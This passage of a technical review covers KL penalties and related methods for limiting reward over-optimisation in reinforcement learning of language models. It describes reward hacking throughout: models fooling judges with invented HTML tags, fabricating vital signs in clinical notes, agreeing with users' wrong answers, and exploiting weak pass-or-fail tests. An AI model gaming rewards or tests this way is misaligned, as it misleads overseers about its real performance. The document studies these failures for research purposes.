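| Chi-squared, states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse seen without one. The choice of what to penalise mattered most in the glucose task, where penalties on actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while penalties on states and actions closed more than 80% of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, every method closed only a small part of that gap.

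Switching from KL to chi-squared made less difference, except in the grid world. For the language model, the gain was 0.13, smaller than the spread between KL runs. Occupancy measures didn't always help either, since a chi-squared penalty that compared only states did worse in traffic than an ordinary KL penalty on actions. The paper chose each penalty's strength by its true reward, which designers can't do in practice, although it found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

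For a language model that answers a single prompt, the whole response is the action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its actions then affect what it sees next. The experiments did not include such a model.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can hold the policy back once the policy has improved on it. With reference resets, the training code periodically makes the current policy the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues did this every 200 steps in most of their summarisation experiments.

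In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. The best policy in each round multiplies the previous one by exp(reward/β), so after i rounds

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is also the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06.

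Ackermann and colleagues made this comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Resets also did better than every fixed penalty they tried, and better than a penalty that kept the original reference but weakened from β to β/2, β/3 and so on. Measured by the gold model, resets raised the win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the three other models, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did equally well without them.

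The team attributes the difference to the path that training takes. At the start of each round, the reward rose and the gradient became large. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. The next round started from a region where the reward was more reliable. Getting this benefit requires training well after the reward has stopped rising, which makes training much slower.

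Another explanation may be how their code applied the KL penalty. It put the penalty in the loss and used the standard estimate from the TRL library. If that was k3, the usual choice with GRPO, the gradient was that of forward KL, and the equivalence with β/i no longer holds. In the three-response example, a single forward KL penalty at β = 2 gives the exploit 56% of the probability, but five rounds at β = 10 give it only 2%. Resets could therefore have helped partly by compensating for a faulty penalty. Repeating the comparison with the penalty in the reward would show whether they did.

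### Favouring flat regions

If smaller gradients go with a more accurate reward, training can aim for them directly. Gradient regularisation, the second method of Ackermann and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient:

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the average proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the parameters changes the reward a lot, and towards broad, flat ones.

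The argument that flat peaks are safer has two steps. First, if the proxy reward hardly changes when the policy's parameters change slightly, it also hardly changes when the policy's actions change slightly, so similar actions seldom receive very different proxy rewards. Second, the argument assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between similar actions, so when two nearly identical actions receive very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy that produces fewer such pairs avoids at least those errors.

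The last step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose close pairs differ by at most 0.5 in true reward, and 10% of the policy's pairs are close but differ by more than 3 in proxy reward. The reward model's average loss in predicting preferences must then exceed the best possible loss by at least 0.02. Reducing the share of such pairs lowers this minimum, but the actual error can still be large. A reward model that steadily overrates longer answers has no sharp peaks, and the argument gives no reason to expect this method to catch it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even cause reward hacking if a proxy had flat regions with wrongly high scores.

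The proof also assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. And the true reward does not always change gradually, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

To estimate the extra term, the code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one set-up, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

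The team compared the methods on AlpacaFarm's instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, one reward checked answers with a rule. Another used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Training | AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | GSM8K accuracy with a model as judge, 1.5B | GSM8K accuracy with a rule, 1.5B |
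|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Reference resets | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularisation worked even better.

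The size of gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty is less certain. The team used one untuned value of β on GSM8K and tried only two for the 3-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm. The AlpacaFarm lead was also much smaller for the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models, at 1.6 percentage points each. When the team repeated the whole procedure twice more with the 1.5-billion model, gradient regularisation led clearly with a weak reward model, but resets did better with the strongest one. None of the trained models exceeded 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would work as well on much larger ones.

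### Penalising only doubtful samples

An ordinary KL penalty applies to good responses as well as exploits. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is needed only where the proxy is wrong, and that it slows learning everywhere else. They train text-to-image models and apply the penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks most doubtful.

The method identifies these images with two other reward models. An image's doubt score is the share of the batch it beats under the proxy, minus the average share it beats under the other two models. An image that beats 95% of the batch under the proxy but only 20% and 30% under the others scores 0.70. The method also resets the reference from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

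The first experiment rewarded legible text in images, and the second rewarded the right objects in the right places, as measured by a test called GenEval. HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences between images, took no part in training and served as a check on overall quality:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
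| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned the tasks almost as well as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But the uniform penalty gave the best HPSv3 score in both experiments, and on the object task GARDO scored below its starting model. The credit for variety explains part of GARDO's result. Without it, GARDO's HPSv3 scores were 9.22 and 8.61.

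The method depends on the additional reward models making different mistakes from the proxy. If all three overrate the same image, its doubt score is low and the policy can exploit the error without penalty, whereas a uniform penalty would still have discouraged it. He and colleagues also point out that running extra reward models could take a lot of compute for video.

### Repairing the judge before training

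None of these limits changes what the proxy rewards. When experts can label a few outputs, developers can instead use the labels to correct the proxy before the main training run. Labelling typical outputs may not help, because they seldom include the rare ones that the proxy overrates.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a way to choose which outputs to label. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current judge's scores, and considers every policy that could be best under some reward in that range. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. In practice, developers first train a policy against the faulty judge, sample from it, and keep its less likely outputs more often. These samples show which outputs the judge's errors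 would encourage. After correcting the judge, the developers train again from the original model.

In one test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, another language model, rewarded complete notes, so training encouraged the writer to invent vital signs. The researchers had a third model revise the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, then trained the writer for 128 updates:

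| Notes used to correct the judge | At least three invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sample | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen notes were enough to prevent the exploit, but quality hardly rose above its starting level, so the corrected judge mainly avoided harm. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the labels and quality scores because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

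A second test used questions with two possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one that the user believed. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising for a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but the same number of labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policies exactly instead of training them, so the result isolates the effect of the choice of labels but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

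Developers usually can't check the assumption that the true reward is close to the judge. If the judge misses a serious problem altogether, the envelope may not reach the outputs that would expose it. Even if it does, experts still have to recognise the error.

### Hedging against errors in the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that limits on distance suppress useful improvement and do not address what the policy should be optimised for. Its method changes the reward signal without new labels. For each prompt, it assumes that the errors in the proxy's scores add up to at most δ in absolute value. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the same possible true reward.

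The result spreads probability over responses with similar scores. Suppose three responses score 3, 2.5 and 1. If δ is 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If δ is 4, the probabilities are about 54%, 42% and 4%. As δ grows further, all three approach one third.

In training, the method adds a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses, and δ increases as the policy's KL divergence from its initial version grows. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the method's gold reward peaked 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79. The main comparison did not include a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that hedging works better than one. Calibrating δ and tuning the other settings required a stronger reward model, which developers may not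 have.

The ideal version of this method does not account for how rare a response was under the reference policy. In the example with the exploit C, the proxy overrates C by 11 points. Even with δ set to exactly 11, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives C a probability of 61%, compared with 1% under a KL penalty at β = 2.

### Can a limit make up for a bad proxy?

These limits restrain the policy but never correct the proxy. The exploit still earns more proxy reward, so the policy would return to it if the limit were lifted. A better reward can also achieve more than a better limit. In the GSM8K experiments, gradient regularisation raised accuracy under the model judge from 1.9% to 67.8%, but replacing the judge with a rule gave 72.9% without any penalty.

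Few tasks have such a rule, and repairing a learned reward requires knowing its errors. A limit doesn't require that knowledge. It protects to the extent that the reference policy already gives good responses more often than exploits, so it fails against an exploit that the reference policy often produces.

Repairs may also need a limit to work. The guarantee for envelope sampling assumes that the final training run includes a KL penalty. It bounds the loss compared with training on the true reward by

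$$\frac{1}{2\beta} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{variance of the remaining error}$$

The coverage factor measures how much more likely a possible final policy could make an output than the labelling sample did. Even if that factor stays the same, halving β doubles the bound, so keeping the same guarantee requires a judge with half the remaining error variance.

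## What does a stronger penalty cost?

A larger β limits the damage a faulty proxy can do, but it also discourages good behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, and this effect is stronger the rarer the behaviour is.

### Good answers that the reference rarely gives

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response once in a million tries. A policy that almost always gives that response has a KL divergence from the reference of about ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If all other responses earn the same lower reward, the excellent one must earn 13.8β more than they do, where β is the penalty coefficient, before the optimal policy under the penalty gives it half the time. For 99% of the time, it must earn 18.4β more.

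With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage can never exceed 1. If the excellent response is the only one that passes, the best policy gives it with these probabilities:

| β | Probability of the excellent response |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The table would be the same if the response were an exploit that passed a badly written test, because the formula uses only the reward and the reference probability. A penalty strong enough to suppress a one-in-a-million exploit therefore also suppresses an equally rare insight with the same reward. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, describes the penalty as improving stability by limiting exploration to what the reference already supports.

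A low β makes a rare response worth learning, but training still has to sample it. A run that samples two million responses would produce this one about twice, unless the policy first learned something similar that made it more likely.

The penalty also preserves the reference's faults. Suppose the reference gives a careless answer 90% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time, and the careful answer earns one point more. The best policy is careless 77% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time at β = 0.5. If both answers earn the same reward, the best policy stays careless 90% of the time at every β.

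### How much learning the penalty costs

*PrAg-PO* (2026) trained language models on mathematics using GRPO with β = 0.04, a value that the TRL library once used. The penalty delayed training collapse, but accuracy stayed well below that of the paper's own method. That method varies the wording of the prompt template, so the gap reflects both the penalty and the templates. Lambert reports that a small KL penalty in TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, likewise made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Penalising every image had a similar drawback in the GARDO experiments.

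How much a penalty harms training depends on how good the reference model is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses where training settles under a KL penalty and concludes that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation when the base model is capable, but can hinder learning when it is weak. In both cases, the penalty lowers accuracy on the training problems.

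A reference policy's actions can also vary too little. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied control tasks in which the reference had learned from recorded demonstrations. Such a policy typically draws each action from a normal distribution. If the reference and the trained policy have the same standard deviation s and their means differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2s²). When d is 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats if s is 0.1 and 50 nats if s is 0.01. Even a slight correction therefore incurs a large penalty when s is very small. The paper found that this made learning slow, unstable and suboptimal, and that setting a minimum value for s did not solve the problem.

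### Variety among good answers

A weak penalty has a cost of its own, because it can leave the policy with very few answers. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher. Under the best policy, their odds are exp(0.1/β). If they instead have equal rewards but reference odds of 1,000 to 1, β has no effect:

| β | Odds with equal reference probability and a reward gap of 0.1 | Odds with equal reward and reference odds of 1,000 to 1 |
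|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from these ratios that the usual settings direct training towards a narrow set of answers. Mode collapse happens when a policy loses all but one or a few of the kinds of answer it could give. On this account, even a perfect optimiser would cause this collapse, because the objective's best policy is already narrow.

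*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the best policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Both proofs are correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, the lower-scoring response in the first column of odds would appear about once in 22,000 samples.

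*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, with the KL term only counteracting it, although the title of the GX-Chen paper might suggest that the penalty is the cause. The remedy in *Expected Return* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would then end at 53% and 47%. But a hundred mediocre answers with a reward of 0.1 each would together get ten times the probability of one excellent answer with a reward of 1.

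GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards of good answers. Under a KL penalty, two answers a and b end up equally likely if

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a method called MARA, which gives rare good answers a bonus that cancels the KL penalty on them. If the reference model favours a common answer over a rare one by 1,000 to 1, and β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.35. The paper reports greater variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. If the proxy is faulty, however, some of the rare answers that score well enough to receive the bonus may be exploits, and the penalty would no longer restrain them.

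Collapse can also occur because a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a small β then favours narrow policies. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One is varied, correct 95% of the time and 1 nat from the reference, while the other repeats a few safe answers, is correct 99.9% of the time and is 6 nats away. The narrow policy's reward is 0.049 higher and its penalty is 5β larger, so it scores higher overall when β is below about 0.01. The paper calls its conclusion a qualitative prediction.

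### What the direction of KL settles

Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering" because of how a limited model behaves when it approximates a fixed target. Minimising reverse KL tends to make the model match one part of the target well, while minimising forward KL tends to make it spread over the whole target. If the model can match the target exactly, both directions give the same result.

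A KL penalty works differently because its direction changes the target itself. The direction also determines which changes are expensive. Suppose the reference solves half of its problems of a certain type with algebra and half with geometry, and training almost eliminates geometry:

| Remaining share of geometry | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.8 |
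| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.2 |

Reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however thoroughly training removes geometry. At β = 0.05, the penalty for losing half of what the model could do is only 0.035 points of reward. Forward KL keeps growing as geometry disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) observed the same asymmetry in training, where raising β reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much more slowly.

A forward KL penalty therefore protects common behaviour better, but it doesn't rule out collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best policy under a forward penalty gives the top strategy a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

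$$\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta} \;\ge\; \frac{1 - p}{\varepsilon}$$

where p is the strategy's reference probability. If p is 0.2, a gap of 80β is enough to guarantee 99%. With a reverse penalty, a gap of 6β is enough. The forward penalty thus permits collapse at a much smaller β, but it also has the weakness that appeared in the three-response example, where it let a rare exploit take over at β = 2. And if all the good answers have equal rewards, both penalties keep them in their reference proportions.

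The experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Training can raise accuracy on single attempts while lowering Pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 1%. The average chance of success rises from 50% to 50.5% with one attempt, but falls from 94% to 59% with twenty.

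Models trained with reverse KL or with no KL term could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The method proposed in the same study first samples answers from the reference model to separate the problems that model nearly always solves from the rest. It then applies a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty to the first group only. In tests on mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method improved both single-attempt accuracy and Pass@k over GRPO.

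The direction of KL may not explain all of that gain, because the method also removes the penalty from hard problems and trains on stored correct answers for easy ones, much like supervised revision. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reverse KL did better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) remove incorrect answers from a pretrained model's distribution and train towards what is left, using a family of divergences that can be adjusted from mode-seeking to mass-covering. On a benchmark of formal proofs, some settings gave higher precision and others covered more theorems. The better setting depends on whether users get one attempt or many.

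### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In recent experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot very little even without a penalty.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

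To find out what predicts forgetting, the team turned to a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network on images of handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing, and these measures predicted it with varying success:

| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
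|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights, best measure | 0.58 |

The widely quoted figure of 0.96 comes from this small network. For the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation. Both figures use the divergence on the new task alone, so developers could monitor it without testing every old skill.

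In the small problem, the team also worked out which correct labelling was closest to the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the source of the labels affected forgetting more than the choice of algorithm.

### Why training on its own samples keeps a policy close

Suppose a network must label an image of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. The original network answers "4" with probability 0.3, "2" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. If training removes the odd answers and rescales the rest, the probabilities of "4" and "2" become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the original network is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which is the minimum for a policy that is always correct. Training on a supervised dataset that happened to label every such image "2" would move the network 2.3 nats.

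Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest perfect policy the network can represent, under conditions that real networks do not fully satisfy. The theorem concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting better. Their experiments also suggest that the cause is training on the model's own samples. A version that learned only from its own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models behaved like supervised training.

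This tendency is weaker with a learned reward model, because such a model seldom gives many answers exactly the same score. Training to raise the average score always pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, and the policies that Gao and colleagues trained without a penalty kept drifting as training continued.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the role of the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or number puzzles, and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Their reinforcement learning runs used β = 0.05, and these are the losses for the two larger models, in percentage points:

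| Trained on | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Setting β to 0 left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Both results suggest that training on the model's own recent samples accounts for most of the protection against forgetting. The runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they provide little evidence about very long training. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far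 from anything the policy already did.

They found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, with a correlation of 0.52 across all their small models, methods and tasks. One Qwen model diverged by 3 nats and lost 14 points, while another diverged by 48 nats and lost only 6. But they pooled tasks whose divergences ranged from below 1 nat to above 1,000, which could hide a closer relationship within each task.

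When forgetting occurs, a KL penalty on the new task's prompts may not be enough. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers also trained on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks.

### A second model in memory

To compute a reference penalty, the code runs each finished response through the reference once, without computing gradients.

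A reference model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training a policy of the same size with a common optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, so the reference adds about an eighth before counting working memory. By the usual estimate, running the reference takes a third as much arithmetic as one training pass over the same tokens. The increase in total time is often smaller, because generating responses one token at a time is slow.

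Developers can sometimes avoid keeping a separate copy of the reference model during training. If training changes only a small add-on to a frozen network, switching off the add-on restores the reference. Li and colleagues' method samples from the reference before training and stores the results, so it needs no reference model during training.

### Choosing β

The mean proxy reward can't be used to choose β, because weakening the penalty never lowers it unless training fails. If training finds the best policy for each β, the derivative of the mean proxy reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. The penalised objective also rises as β falls. In the three-response example, the mean proxy reward kept rising even as the exploit took over.

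Any method of choosing β needs evidence about the true reward that is independent of the proxy. A sweep trains a separate policy at each of several values of β and compares their outputs using human judgements or a judge model that took no part in training. Since β acts through an exponent, it makes sense to space the values by a roughly constant factor, for example 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Those five values require five full training runs, or more if results vary between random seeds.

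β values from other projects are only a rough guide. Lambert notes that open-instruct, an open training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. The same β would restrain a policy differently if the reward scale were different, or if the code summed the penalty over a response instead of averaging it over tokens. For a 1,000-token response, summing makes the penalty 1,000 times larger than averaging does.

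Setting a target KL and letting a controller adjust β avoids the problem of reward scale. But someone still has to choose the target, and the best one varies with the reward model and its training data. Finding it takes a sweep over targets or a run with regular checks of the true reward.

Early stopping requires only one training run. Developers train with a fairly weak penalty, save the policy at intervals and keep the version that the held-out judge prefers. This works well if the penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early, as Gao and colleagues found. However, the AlpacaFarm results of Ackermann and colleagues favour keeping a KL penalty alongside early stopping.

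The judge has to make different mistakes from the proxy, or it will approve the same exploits. It also needs enough comparisons to tell the saved versions apart. Detecting a five-point difference in win rate between two versions takes about 800 comparisons per version, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Collecting that many human judgements is expensive, so developers may use a model to narrow the choice and people to check the remaining versions on new prompts.

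## Why do many recent training recipes leave the penalty out?

Setting the penalty coefficient β to zero means developers don't have to tune it or run a reference model. Many who train on verifiable rewards now do this.

In 2025, two open recipes for mathematical reasoning set the pattern of training without a KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, trained base models with PPO and a rule that checked the final answer, and response length and test scores kept rising without the penalty. *DAPO*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, argued that training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model without moving it far from where it started, but that a model has to move far to learn to reason at length.

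When the penalty is summed over a long response, it can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a policy differs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token and writes solutions of 5,000 tokens. The divergence over a whole response is then 250 nats. If a correct answer earns one point, a β of 0.001 subtracts 0.25 points, while a β of 0.01 subtracts 2.5 points. With the larger β, the policy would score higher by copying the reference, even if its answer were then wrong.

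The reasoning training for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 also left out the penalty. Lambert quotes the reason given for GLM-5 as "to accelerate RL improvement". Ai2, a non-profit research institute, removed the penalty for OLMo 3 and reported that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Lambert also shows curves from an earlier Ai2 run that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β at zero. Over about a million episodes, the verifiable reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own samples with a pass-or-fail reward tends to keep it fairly close to where it began.

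Accounts of the Kimi models differ partly because "KL penalty" can mean two things. Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. The training objective in *Kimi K2* (2025) does contain a term that discourages movement away from the policy that generated the current samples. This limits each update, but nothing pulls the policy back to a fixed starting point.

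By October 2026, setting the penalty's coefficient to zero was common enough to need little justification. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective with its reference penalty, then sets the coefficient to zero and cites other recent work. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive only at the end of a task. Some researchers also omit the penalty when they train on a learned reward model, as in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

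Other developers have kept a penalty. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 to train R1-Zero, its first reasoning model trained without supervised fine-tuning, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company says the best penalty strength varies by domain, and a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on two research agents, uses a KL penalty to protect exploration and does not present it as a defence against reward hacking. When an attempt fails, training lowers the probability of its tokens, including some that were already improbable. Repeated many times, this can leave the policy with too little variety. The developers therefore increase the penalty's coefficient for a token when the attempt had a negative advantage and the token's log-probability is below a threshold.

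### What the penalty cost in TMax

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the penalty. Qwen models were trained to complete tasks in a command-line terminal, and a program checked the result at the end. Each attempt could use up to 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens. Each batch contained 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, and most runs were planned to last 500 steps.

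Runs often collapsed after step 300. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but runs without it earned more reward overall, so the final recipe set β to zero. The card for Ai2's *tmax 8b*, a model released from the project, lists the same value. The paper doesn't report the β used in the test or how much reward was lost with the penalty.

The comparison also used training reward, which is a proxy. If some of the extra reward without a penalty came from exploiting weak tests, losing it would have been a benefit. Separating that reward from real improvement would require scoring both sets of models on tasks with more reliable checks.

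Terminal tasks often need more than 20 turns, and instability increased after ten. Longer tasks may be less stable partly because small differences accumulate. If each turn had a 5% chance of a numerical mismatch changing the agent's command, 23% of attempts would be affected after five turns and 64% after 20. Each changed command can also change what the terminal returns, so later turns start from a different situation.

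Ivison and colleagues name other likely causes of the instability. Qwen 3.5's architecture made mismatches between the generation and training software more common, and overloaded machines sometimes ran commands slowly during training. But Qwen 3 8B, which has a different architecture, was unstable in similar ways.

A reference penalty addresses these causes only indirectly, by pulling the policy back towards a version that worked. This pull could explain the milder collapses. Lambert, a co-author of the TMax paper, argues that the main cause of failure in such training is now drift from the sampling policy rather than from the initial model.

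The final recipe still had several restraints. It used DPPO to limit divergence from the sampling policy, and higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce mismatches. Taking 32 attempts per task instead of 8 also made training more stable. The team tested the model every 100 steps on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of terminal tasks, and kept the best version. This is a form of early stopping, so it partly replaces a reference penalty.

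With this recipe, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite. The team also used that benchmark to choose the version of the model, so the other results are more reliable evidence. The model's score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. Training without a penalty evidently did not damage those abilities. A 27-billion-parameter model gained less, and its Terminal-Bench Lite score went from 70.8% to 68.6%, a change within the margin of error.

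### Why a test can be harder to exploit than a reward model

Lambert links the decline of the penalty to the shift from reward models to verifiable rewards, which he writes are much less prone to over-optimisation. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because the policy might exploit them during large-scale training.

A reward model can score a strange response higher than any good one. A program that compares final answers gives a correct answer 1 and everything else 0, so repeated words, flattery and extra length don't raise the score, and a policy that already answers correctly can't score any higher.

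An exploit of a pass-or-fail test also cannot score more than an honest solution. In the idealised training described earlier, two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. Suppose the starting policy exploits a test in one of every thousand attempts. If training then removes all failures, the final share of exploits depends on how often the policy could already solve the task honestly:

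| Honest passes before training | Exploits before training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 100% |

The argument for verifiable rewards is therefore strong when the model can solve the tasks. It fails when a task is too hard, or when a faulty test rejects every legitimate solution, because then only exploits earn reward. Real networks may also learn exploits faster than the table suggests, because a single trick can earn reward on every coding task, while the solution to one task may help little with the next.

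In this model, a KL penalty can reduce the total number of passes but not change the proportion that are exploits, because it multiplies the odds of every pass by the same factor, exp(1/β). With β at 0.2, exploits on the unsolvable task in the last row would rise to only 13% of attempts. But the policy would pass the task with 1% honest passes just 62% of the time, counting exploits. At β = 0.1, the policy would exploit the unsolvable task 96% of the time.

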